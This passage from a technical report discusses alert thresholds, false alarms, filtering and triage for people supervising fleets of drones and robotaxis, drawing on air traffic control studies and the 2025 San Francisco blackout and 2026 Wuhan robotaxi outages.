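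This figure is easy to misapply to a fleet. In the joystick experiment, reliability meant the share of trials in which the detector was right, and half the trials contained a failure. The original invented detector is right on about 99.99% of its checks, well above 70%, yet 86% of its alerts are false. The review did not set a limit for the share of alerts that are real. If a designer applied the 70% to that share, the original detector would fall far short at 14%, and the stricter setting would also fail at 57%.

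Even if a poor detector is worse than none for a single aircraft, it may be better than none for a large fleet. A pilot watching a few gauges on one aircraft can manage without a detector, as the unaided group did when it caught 92% of failures while busy, but nobody can watch 20 indicators on each of 250 drones.

### The "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

People may stop responding to alerts after too many false ones. Laboratory participants responded more slowly after false alarms, and Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which staff responded more slowly to real events. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on robot alerts, also cite a driving study in which people had less confidence in a skid warning when more of its alarms came early. A low threshold triggers alerts early, so some may look false because the danger is not yet visible.

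Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software projects that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) report in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that some collisions have been partly attributed to the cry-wolf effect.

The same researchers examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five US control facilities and reported in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, nor did their aircraft come too close more often. False alarms therefore did not appear to have taught controllers to ignore alerts. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they had already seen the conflict.

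This is strong evidence that a high false-alarm rate does not inevitably make professionals ignore alerts, but it is weaker evidence about fleets. Air traffic controllers watch the traffic continuously and have the conflict alert as a backup. The supervisor of 250 drones has about two seconds an hour for each and depends on the detector to know where to look. In addition, more than half of the controllers' alerts were real, compared with 14% in the original invented fleet. With only five facilities, some other difference between them could also have hidden an effect.

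Other studies of US air traffic control found more unnecessary alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in facilities that handle en route aircraft. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to and when. This method could count a real alert as a nuisance because a controller ignored it, so it can't rule out the cry-wolf effect.

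In an earlier report by the same team, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), controllers did not respond to most alerts. Many of the alerts were very brief, so some may have ended before anyone needed to act, and in other cases the controller may already have acted. The lack of response therefore doesn't necessarily show that false alarms had led controllers to ignore alerts. Similarly, a company that measures its supervisors' compliance by counting unanswered alerts would need to know which alerts were real and whether the supervisor had already dealt with the problem.

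A more extreme case comes from West African airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that, of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said they reduced their awareness of the situation. The survey recorded only opinions, and two real alerts are too few to measure whether controllers responded more slowly. The alerts came only about once a day, so the complaints were probably more about distraction and distrust than about the time the alerts took.

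Organisations can also lose patience with false alarms. According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely. A system that is switched off misses every real hazard, so false alarms can lead to misses even though the cry-wolf effect on individual controllers may be in dispute.

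### Trusting the detector too much

A detector that is nearly always right can make people complacent, so that they stop checking it. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues with an automated aid that occasionally misdiagnosed faults. The aid helped participants find faults and answer messages, but about half followed a wrong diagnosis. Those with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

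The other half did not follow the wrong diagnosis, so people with the same aid can respond to it very differently. A designer who looks only at the average supervisor would miss this. Two supervisors who see the same alerts might need different training because one accepts too much and the other checks everything.

Conklin and colleagues cite research that found complacency to be worse when people have several tasks and when the automation's reliability stays constant. Both conditions would apply to someone supervising a large fleet with a consistently good detector. Raising the threshold could make complacency worse. The supervisor would see a higher share of real alerts and gain confidence in the detector, while the extra misses would produce no alerts to reduce that confidence. In the invented fleet, the company would have to tell supervisors that misses had become four times as common,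 because they might not notice.

### Detectors for several vehicles

Most of these experiments used one simulated aircraft and one detector, but Dixon and colleagues report that Levinthal and Wickens found similar harm from false alarms when people supervised two or four simulated drones.

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) asked non-experts to monitor three or six robots moving along planned routes on a map. Every five seconds a robot strayed from its route, and it might stop completely if nobody corrected it. In half the conditions, a warning also appeared in a list beside the map. Participants were more likely to fixate on the alerts in these conditions.

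A supervisor who watches the alert list instead of the map depends on the detector, and may not notice a robot that strays without triggering an alert. The experiment does not show what happens when each new robot brings its own alerts, because the six-robot condition had no more problems in total than the three-robot one, only more places to look. Problems also occurred every five seconds, whereas in a delivery fleet hours may pass between real ones.

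A fleet detector monitors many indicators, and some will be more accurate than others. Ideally, a supervisor would learn to act quickly on the accurate ones and check the rest. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people do this by having 36 participants monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own detector, one more reliable than the other. The results suggest that participants did not judge the two detectors separately.

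If supervisors behave in the same way, one unreliable indicator can reduce their trust in all the others. For example, ten new mission indicators with frequent false alarms might make the supervisor slower to respond to a battery alert that is nearly always right. A designer choosing a threshold for one indicator should therefore consider how its false alarms could affect responses to the others.

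### Thresholds that change during a shift

The harm a false alarm does depends on how busy the supervisor is, so the best threshold can change from hour to hour. Conklin and colleagues proposed in 2026 that software should adjust the threshold automatically for the crew member who monitors a submarine's computer network. Their system would estimate workload from measures such as how often the submarine manoeuvres and how many other vessels are nearby. It would separately estimate how exposed the network is to attack.

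When the crew is busy, the software would raise the alert threshold, but only for low-value alerts. It would lower the threshold when exposure is high. The crew of a submarine that is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection would therefore see fewer minor alerts, while a crew that has opened a communications link during a quiet period would see more. Estimating workload and exposure separately prevents the software from hiding serious alerts just because the crew is busy.

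A drone fleet would need the same separation. In a storm, the supervisor is busy, so a false alarm does more harm, but the base rate of real problems is also higher. In the threshold rule, the first change raises the best threshold and the second lowers it. If the harm from a false alarm and the base rate both rose tenfold, the best threshold would barely change. Software that raised every threshold under high workload would hide battery and motor faults when they were most likely.

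Conklin and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they acknowledge that it could make people complacent. They want the software to record everything it handles without the crew and to make people review a sample from time to time. A moving threshold also makes it harder to interpret a lack of alerts. A supervisor who hears nothing about late parcels might conclude that deliveries are on time, when the software has only stopped reporting delays. The display would need to show that the threshold has changed.

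## Deciding which alerts reach the supervisor, and in what order

The threshold determines which readings raise an alert. Software can then combine some alerts, hold others back and sort the rest before any reach the supervisor. This helps most when alerts come in bunches, because they often have a common cause.

### Twelve alerts from eight drones

In this invented example, eight of the fleet's 50 drones raise 12 alerts within two minutes, while a strong headwind crosses part of the delivery area. The supervisor again takes 90 seconds per alert, so the batch is 18 minutes of work.

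| Drone | Alerts | What else the system has on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Motor hot; power use high; speed low | In the headwind, but one motor draws far more current than the others. A landing site is in reach for 3 more minutes. |
| B | Power use high | In the headwind, with enough charge to get home |
| C | Power use high | In the headwind, with enough charge to get home |
| D | Power use high | In the headwind, without enough charge to get home. It has to divert within 8 minutes. |
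| E | Off route; parcel late | The supervisor approved a detour ten minutes ago. |
| F | Position signal weak | It can hover safely while it searches for the signal. |
| G | Request for help: landing spot blocked | It can hover for 6 minutes, and will then fly home with the parcel. |
| H | Battery cold (twice) | The temperature keeps crossing the limit, and the drone is already warming the battery. |

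The software first **merges** alerts that share a cause. Drone A's three alerts become one message about a motor, and the pairs from E and H become one message each. The alerts from B, C and D become a single message about the headwind, which leaves six messages in total.

Merging alerts can hide the vehicle that most needs attention. "Headwind affecting three drones" would be accurate, but the supervisor would not learn that drone D cannot get home. A merged alert should therefore be given the severity level of the worst problem it covers and name the vehicle that has it.

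Next, the software **suppresses** alerts that the context explains. The approved detour accounts for both of E's alerts, and the headwind accounts for the power use of B and C, which have charge to spare. Five messages remain, about A, D, F, G and H.

It is safer to merge related alerts before deciding which to drop. Drone A has a hot motor and high power use, but it is also flying into the wind. Software that looked only at its power use could attribute the reading to the wind and drop the alert, even though the reading and the hot motor together are evidence of a fault.

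An explanation should also cover only as much of a deviation as it predicts. If the headwind is expected to raise power use by 25%, a drone using 60% more still needs an alert. E's alert should return if the drone leaves the detour.

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes a rule of this kind, used in software that monitored simulated Army units. Warning commanders whenever two friendly units were close enough to shoot each other by mistake produced far too many alerts. The battle plan gave each unit its own area, so the software raised an alert only when one unit strayed into the other's area within weapons range. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledged that the rule would miss a unit that was in the right place but facing the wrong way.

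The software then **leaves to the vehicle** whatever the vehicle can resolve. F can look for its signal and H can warm its battery. Each needs a time limit, after which the alert goes to the supervisor. If F gets 30 seconds and the signal does not return, the supervisor will start 30 seconds late, which is acceptable only because F can hover safely. In a second system by Wilkins and colleagues, for teams of robots, a robot that lost sight of its target received an alert at once so it could start searching. The person in charge could get the alert later if the robot had not found the target after a set interval.

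Three messages are left, which take 4.5 minutes instead of 18.

The software **ranks** these alerts by consequence and time remaining. A and D could both crash, and A has less time, so A comes first. G comes last because at worst it will bring a parcel back. At 90 seconds per alert, the supervisor can reach all three in time. If the supervisor had taken all 12 alerts in order of arrival, and D's had come last, they would have reached it after 16.5 minutes, more than twice the time available.

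Ranking by time alone would put G ahead of D. This does no harm if everything goes to plan, but if A takes five minutes and the supervisor then turns to G, they will finish with D exactly at its eight-minute limit. Avoiding a missed delivery isn't worth that risk.

Finally, the software **attaches** the information the supervisor needs to make a decision. For D, that might be "Cannot reach home because of headwind. Divert within 8 minutes. Nearest free landing site 2 km east."

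These operations are much less effective against isolated false alarms, which make up most of the seven alerts an hour in the original hypothetical fleet. A false motor alert with no related alert and nothing in the context to explain it would still reach the supervisor, who therefore still depends on a sensible alert threshold.

### What belongs in the alert itself

The Air Force trainers wanted to see an anomaly's type and severity immediately and were willing to look up the rest. Cook and Smallman's list of useful outputs also included the anomaly's impact and priority, and enough information to check that the detector was working properly.

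This suggests a short alert, much like the message for drone D, with the details one step away. Wilkins and colleagues designed theirs the same way, so the user could judge at a glance whether to leave other work.

The trainers' answers need some adjustment for a fleet. They taught people to fly aircraft that each had a crew, and they were predicting what they would want from a detector they had never used. A fleet supervisor has to choose which problem to take first, which someone with one aircraft seldom does, so the alert should probably include the time left to act, even if it leaves out the exact duration of the fault.

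### When an alert is worth the interruption

An alert can be true and new but still come at a bad time. To account for this, Wilkins and colleagues estimated what they called the value of an alert. They weighed the value of the information, meaning how much it would help the person make a decision, against how disruptive it would be to interrupt that person now. A late parcel might be worth an alert in a quiet hour but not while a drone is losing a motor.

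Information the supervisor already has is not news, but it may still be useful as a reminder. For example, the supervisor of the invented fleet approved E's detour ten minutes ago and may have forgotten about the closed airspace when sending another drone the same way.

Wilkins and colleagues did not calculate these values as numbers, because nobody could list every decision a commander might face and what each would be worth. Instead, their software sorted possible alerts into a few priority levels, using rules that military experts helped to develop and that users could adjust. Many of the rules prevented repetition:

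- After an alert about an enemy, the software held back similar alerts about the same enemy for 90 seconds. For friendly units, the interval was 120 seconds.
- It did not repeat an alert about a threat unless the threat had become significantly stronger or closer.
- A unit counted as late only after 30 seconds, and as out of position only when it was 150 metres away from where it should have been. A closely coordinated mission could use tighter limits.
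- After 12 minutes, an earlier alert was no longer a reason to hold back a new one, because the user might have forgotten it.

These rules treated every recent alert as noticed, because the software had almost no way to detect what the user was aware of. If a busy commander overlooked an alert, the software would hold back the repeats that might have caught their attention. A fleet system could avoid this by starting the interval only when the supervisor opens or acknowledges the alert.

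The method ran in two systems. The Army system was for operations with hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and gave commanders at three levels their own copy. The other system monitored a handful of robots, and the researchers tried it in simulation and with two real robots hunting for two others. They built its first version from the Army software in about a week, which suggests that the method transfers fairly easily between different kinds of team.

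The best-known result comes from the Army system's harder test scenario. During 90 minutes of detailed simulation, the software received more than 45,000 events, and the battalion commander's copy issued 73 alerts. The researchers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were not worth issuing, and that none of these were in the most urgent category. They also concluded that the software raised an alert for every important situation.

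The result is encouraging, but the people judging the alerts had helped develop the system, and Wilkins and colleagues themselves called the judgements subjective. They did not measure whether commanders made better or faster decisions with the software, and had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm performance. The percentage covers only the alerts that the software issued. The claim that the software held back nothing important rests on the same group's opinion rather than a count of suppressed alerts that should have gone through.

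A supervisor can still be flooded when nearly all the alerts are worth having. The battalion commander received 73 alerts in 90 minutes, or about 49 an hour, four times the industrial target. At 90 seconds each, they would have taken almost 110 minutes to deal with. Many probably took only a glance, though, and a real commander has staff.

### Suggesting the next vehicle or choosing it

A supervisor with a ranked list can still ignore the ranking. Software could instead open the next vehicle automatically, which would save the time spent choosing and keep a tired supervisor from choosing badly. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) tested both arrangements in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*.

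Their participants supervised simulated robots that collected objects from a building. In each eight-minute session, they gained a point for each object and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. In an earlier experiment with 16 people, scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people sent too many robots inside and could not get them all out in time. They could have left some robots unused, but only three people did.

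The researchers used these results to build a model of the task, and searched for the best order in which to attend to the robots in each minute. The model predicted that people with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed this order. Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three ways:

- They chose each robot themselves, with short messages showing what each one needed.
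- They chose for themselves, but the software highlighted the robots it recommended.
- They pressed a "Next" button and the software chose. They could switch off its choice of a particular robot.

Letting the software choose did not produce the predicted gain. Average scores were lowest in this version, although the differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance. People took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they first had to work out what was happening to a robot they hadn't picked. They rated their workload lower, but many were frustrated that they could not go to the robot they wanted. Eight of the 12 liked this version least, and eight liked the highlighted recommendations best.

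Even then, people's choices matched the software's recommendations only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% when they could not see the recommendations. Several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed.

Crandall and colleagues concluded that software should guide a person's attention, not dictate it. Their evidence is stronger on preference than on performance, because 12 people are too few to rule out a useful gain or a moderate loss in performance. The case for letting people choose what to attend to may also be weaker in a large fleet. Someone with eight robots can check them all before choosing, but the supervisor of 250 drones mostly has to rely on the software's ranking.

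Adding the extra 1.6 seconds to the 90 seconds per alert in the invented fleet would raise the average wait with 250 drones from 9.9 minutes to 11.7. Including the problem and the options in the alert might save those 1.6 seconds, because the supervisor would have less to work out.

A person can also do the sorting. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes a fleet manager who watches the whole fleet, handles error messages, prioritizes vehicles' requests and passes driving tasks to a remote operator. The remote operator can then concentrate on one vehicle, but the fleet manager still has to read all the messages and so remains exposed to alert floods.

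### Five ways to share detection

Designers decide separately for each kind of alert how much of the sorting to give to the software. They can describe the options using Cook and Smallman's five-step scale, which sets out what the software and the person each do. Cook and Smallman did not measure the effects on workload and errors, so any claims about those effects are inferences.

| Step | Who does what | Supervisor's workload | Chance of catching a wrong suppression |
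|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | The person finds every abnormal reading. | Impossible for a large fleet | The software suppresses nothing, but the person overlooks a lot. |
| Human delegated | The software flags every abnormal reading, and the person reviews them all. | High, and grows with the fleet | The software suppresses nothing, but a hurried person may dismiss a real problem. |
| Human supervised | The software flags a selection, and the person approves or dismisses each one. | Lower | Fair if the person can see what the software left out, otherwise poor |
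| Nearly autonomous | The software decides which readings matter, and the person has a limited time to dismiss its alerts. | Lower still, because doing nothing counts as agreement | Poor when the person is busy |
| Fully autonomous | The software decides, and the person cannot review or dismiss anything. | None for sorting | None during the shift |

At the "human supervised" step, in the middle of the scale, the person can approve or dismiss the alerts that the software presents, but the wording leaves unclear whether they can see the others. Two products could both fit that description even if a wrongly suppressed alert were visible in only one of them, so a buyer should ask about this separately.

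The 13 experts who filled in the scale used all five steps to describe the ideal future division of work. They wanted people more involved in complex mission questions, such as whether an event would affect customer satisfaction, and wanted more human involvement or approval as events became more critical. Cook and Smallman had asked them to consider whether a task needs long experience, how much the right answer depends on context, how many things someone must process at once, and how bad a failure would be.

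Those criteria would put the alerts in the invented batch at different steps. The software could handle F's weak signal without review, because hovering is safe and usually solves the problem. It could also choose which late parcels to mention. The supervisor should probably see every motor-fault alert, even though some will be false.

### Machine-learned triage

People wrote the rules described so far, but researchers are also developing triage software, which sorts cases by urgency and draws more broadly on a vehicle's data. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for people who remotely support a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The assistant uses compact messages from the vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need a person, explain their situation and evaluate what each vehicle plans to do. It therefore both ranks cases and provides the information needed for a decision.

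It is hard to find published tests from 2025 and 2026 that measure how well supervisors perform when a machine-learning or language model triages vehicle alerts. The eye-tracking cues in *Eyes on the Mission* improved people's performance but did not sort alerts.

Even an accurate triage tool needs such a test. Crandall and colleagues' model predicted a gain that did not appear when people used its recommendations. Supervisors could also ignore a good tool, or follow it when it is wrong, as about half the participants did with the fault-finding aid that Manzey and colleagues tested.

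A fluent written explanation is one more thing for the supervisor to check. A language model could correctly pick out drone A but wrongly give the headwind as the cause. The supervisor might then send the drone on a longer, sheltered route when it needs to land at once. A test should therefore record whether people took the right action in time, including when the tool ranked the wrong vehicle first or gave the wrong reason.

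### Problems that the filter hides

A filter can suppress an alert about a real problem, leaving the supervisor with no sign that anything is wrong. It is also more automation that somebody has to watch, which Bainbridge warned about, as did Cook and Smallman. This objection is sound, and none of the usual replies fully answers it.

Someone can check the filter by auditing a sample of the alerts it hides, as Conklin and colleagues proposed for their submarine software. Suppose the invented fleet's filter hides half of the alerts, or about 83 a day, and 1 in 100 of these points to a real problem. Checking 30 random hidden alerts gives a 26% chance of finding at least one that does. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95%, but takes seven and a half hours at 90 seconds each.

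Auditing the alerts that the filter holds back is too much work for a supervisor on shift, so someone else should do it. They could check a larger share of the alerts that would be most dangerous to suppress, and search the records of every incident for alerts that the filter had held back. An audit can correct a bad filtering rule, but usually too late to help the vehicle that exposed the problem.

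Keeping suppressed alerts viewable gives the supervisor a chance to catch an error in time. It seems better to show them next to the vehicle they concern than in a separate list, which would probably go unread or take away the benefit of the filter if the supervisor read it all. With the alerts shown by vehicle, a supervisor who opens drone B for another reason can see that its power use is high and that the software attributes this to wind.

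The third safeguard is to **limit what the software may suppress**. In the invented fleet, the software could hide alerts about late parcels, but could only merge or rank alerts about faults that could bring a drone down. The experts' wish for more human involvement in critical events supports this limit. Suppression should also end after a set time or when the problem gets worse, as it did in the Army system. Even with these limits, protected alerts can still cause a flood if many vehicles develop serious faults at once.

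Letting supervisors adjust the filter makes these limits more important. Al-Hussaini and colleagues would let them choose alert conditions from a list or write their own, such as a warning when a robot is about to cross a risky area. This is reasonable because different missions need different alerts. But a supervisor who takes over at a shift change inherits the previous supervisor's settings, and might assume there is no problem when the filter has suppressed an alert. The handover should include what the filter is hiding.

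The filter can also fail. If it stops passing alerts on, the screen looks the same as on a quiet day. Wilkins and colleagues said that problems with incoming data or the monitoring software should also raise alerts, and their robot system warned the user if a robot had not reported for five seconds. A fleet could check its filter in a similar way, for example by sending a test alert through it every few minutes and warning the supervisor if the test does not arrive.

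Small changes elsewhere in the system can also make a filter's rules outdated. Between Crandall and colleagues' two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and the average time for a visual search fell from 20 seconds to 15. This made the model's predictions inaccurate until the researchers entered the new times. A company should therefore retest its filter and ranking after every significant update to the vehicles, the screens or the detector.

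## Preparing for many vehicles alerting at once

Most of the calculations so far assumed that vehicles raise alerts independently. But a power cut, a storm, a lost data network or a software fault can leave many of them needing help within minutes. A supervisor who is free most of the day may then be unable to cope.

### Fifty alerts at the same moment

Suppose all 50 drones in the invented fleet lose their navigation signal at once, and each raises one alert. The supervisor still clears 40 alerts an hour, and the usual 6.95 an hour keep coming in. The time needed to empty the queue is:

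*Hours to clear = alerts waiting ÷ (alerts cleared per hour − new alerts per hour)*

That gives 50 ÷ (40 − 6.95) = 1.51 hours, or 91 minutes. If the supervisor takes the alerts in order, the 50 drones wait 37 minutes on average, compared with 19 seconds on a normal day. If a drone can safely hold its position for 15 minutes, the supervisor can finish only ten of the alerts in time.

The fleet's average alert rate would barely show such a surge. One surge a month adds 50 alerts to about 5,000, which raises the average from 6.95 an hour to 7.02.

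| How the invented fleet's supervisors handle the surge | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|
| One supervisor, 90 seconds per alert | 91 minutes |
| One supervisor, 45 seconds per alert | 41 minutes |
| Two supervisors from the start | 41 minutes |
| Two supervisors, the second arriving after 20 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Two supervisors, 45 seconds per alert | 20 minutes |

A second supervisor cuts the time to clear the backlog by more than half. About 7 of the 40 alerts that one person can clear in an hour are routine, which leaves about 33 for the backlog. Two people can clear 80 alerts with the same 7 routine ones, which leaves about 73. Halving the time per alert has the same effect.

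The 91-minute estimate is probably too low. If pressure slowed the supervisor to two minutes per alert, clearing the queue would take 130 minutes. If the lost signal triggered four indicators on each drone and the software did not merge them, the supervisor would have 200 alerts and about six hours of work.

Waiting vehicles can also develop new problems. If 50 drones are in the queue and each raises another alert more often than every 91 minutes, alerts will come in faster than the supervisor clears them. A hovering drone would run low on charge well within that time. Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. The Machine Record's incident database entry *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing.

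### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented surge so far happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

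Two documents from early 2026 give the details. One is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service. The other is the city's answer, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the fire, police and emergency management departments. Together they give this timeline:

- **Noon:** Waymo detects the first dark signals. It says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the next few hours.
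- **2:20 p.m.:** Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other fire crews in.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down.
- **5:14 p.m.:** An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late.
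- **5:43 p.m.:** A dispatcher calls about a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later.
- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or bring them back.
- **6 to 8 p.m.:** The city gets more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but that figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 for people to retrieve by hand. SFCTA also reports 63 manual retrievals.

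Waymo pointed out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a two-minute wait. A fleet can therefore handle most situations by itself and still produce more requests than its staff can answer.

A two-minute stop also adds as much to the count as a 40-minute stop. The city's records contain more information about the harm, although they are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes.

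Dispatchers, who were already handling 40% more emergency calls than usual, also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A company that plans only for messages from its vehicles can overlook phone calls about stuck vehicles.

### What carries over to anomaly detectors

During the blackout, Waymo's cars sent confirmation requests themselves, and no separate anomaly detector had flagged them. We therefore can't tell from the blackout how many false alarms a detector would raise in a crisis, or how readily people would act on them. But a queue forms the same way in either case, because one event sets off many messages and people answer them one at a time.

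A car that has asked for confirmation stands still while it waits, so everyone behind it notices the delay. But a drone that a detector has flagged may keep flying with a failing battery in the meantime, and nobody will see the harm until it is serious.

### Why the backlog formed

Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* that several experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile phone network, and with it the cars' link to remote staff. Waymo later described requests that were answered slowly, which makes a network failure less likely to have been the main cause.

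Waymo attributed the backlog to confirmation checks it had introduced out of caution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. The checks had worked in smaller outages. Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

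The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested a third explanation, which he labelled speculation. Companies may have poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, which would lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam requires freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

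These explanations are compatible. The confirmation checks determined how many requests the cars made, and the staff and their tools determined how quickly the cars got answers. Managers determined how long the cars kept carrying passengers into the affected area.

Waymo's fixes offer some support for both critics. It added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals so that it could react sooner, which suggests that managers had lacked adequate warning. It also added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that the cars can account for the shared cause.

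But the backlog can't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before requests surged. To work out how much each cause contributed, an outsider would need the number of requests, the number of agents on duty and the time per answer for each part of the afternoon.

### What Waymo and its regulators have disclosed

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential, and its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the number of stoppages.

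At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. SFCTA reports that the company declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

Two weeks before the hearing, Waymo published a worldwide total of about 70 agents on duty, but how many were working during the blackout or could turn to San Francisco cannot be determined from that figure. Later in March, Axios reported that about half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. According to Reuters, only the specially trained American team can move a stopped car, so an agent elsewhere could respond to a car's request for help but could not move it out of an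 ambulance's way.

The CPUC approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August 2026 over the objection of San Diego's transit system, which cited the blackout and the risk that cars would block its buses and trolleys. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the CPUC replied that road safety is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and concluded that its description of response teams and messages to riders answered their question. The disposition contains no finding about what went wrong in December, so the approval is not evidence that the new measures would work in another blackout.

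### A different kind of failure in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

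Police said nobody was hurt, but Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China stopped issuing new autonomous driving licences and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors.

In San Francisco, the traffic lights failed, and most of the cars could continue once they had an answer. "System failure" is vague, but it suggests the fault in Wuhan lay in something the cars shared, such as their software or a central server. If such a fault prevents cars from moving or receiving messages, more remote staff won't get them off the road. A company therefore needs to plan for both kinds of failure.

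### Safe actions that need no answer

A vehicle that can make itself safe does not have to wait for the supervisor. In the hypothetical fleet, if 25 of the 50 drones could respond to the lost signal by landing at a suitable site on their own, the supervisor would have only the other 25 alerts to handle and would finish in 45 minutes instead of 91.

Several robotaxi companies have told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. As the senator's office points out, this assumes that the car can reach the side of the road without help. A stopped vehicle is safe only if it is in a suitable place, and in San Francisco and Wuhan many were not. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would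 not may deserve a lower automation rating.

A default can also fail because every vehicle follows it at once. If all 50 drones fly home and the base can land one a minute, the last will wait 49 minutes. Designers could avoid this by spreading the drones over several landing sites, but a storm might close some of them.

Another option is to let the vehicle go ahead if nobody answers within a set time. This would have shortened many of the waits in San Francisco. But the vehicle sends a request because its software has low confidence, so a time limit would reduce some of the delay and raise the risk of entering a junction at the wrong moment. A time limit makes more sense for a vehicle at a dark signal with no traffic in sight than for one facing a police officer's hand signals.

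### One decision for many vehicles

If many vehicles have the same problem, the supervisor can solve it once for all of them. Suppose 40 of the 50 hypothetical drones can follow the same instruction, such as landing at the nearest free site, and the other ten need individual attention. If the supervisor takes five minutes to choose the instruction and check which drones it suits, the queue would be empty after about 24 minutes, sooner than with a second supervisor.

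Someone must first recognise that the alerts have a common cause. If alerts in the invented fleet were independent, five or more would arrive in the same minute only about once in 12 years of continuous flying. Software could therefore treat five alerts from different drones in one minute as a likely surge. Waymo's new alert for sudden increases in requests has a similar purpose. Such an alert may come late when trouble builds slowly. In San Francisco, traffic signals were dark for about five hours before the requests surged, so counting the dark signals would have given an earlier warning.

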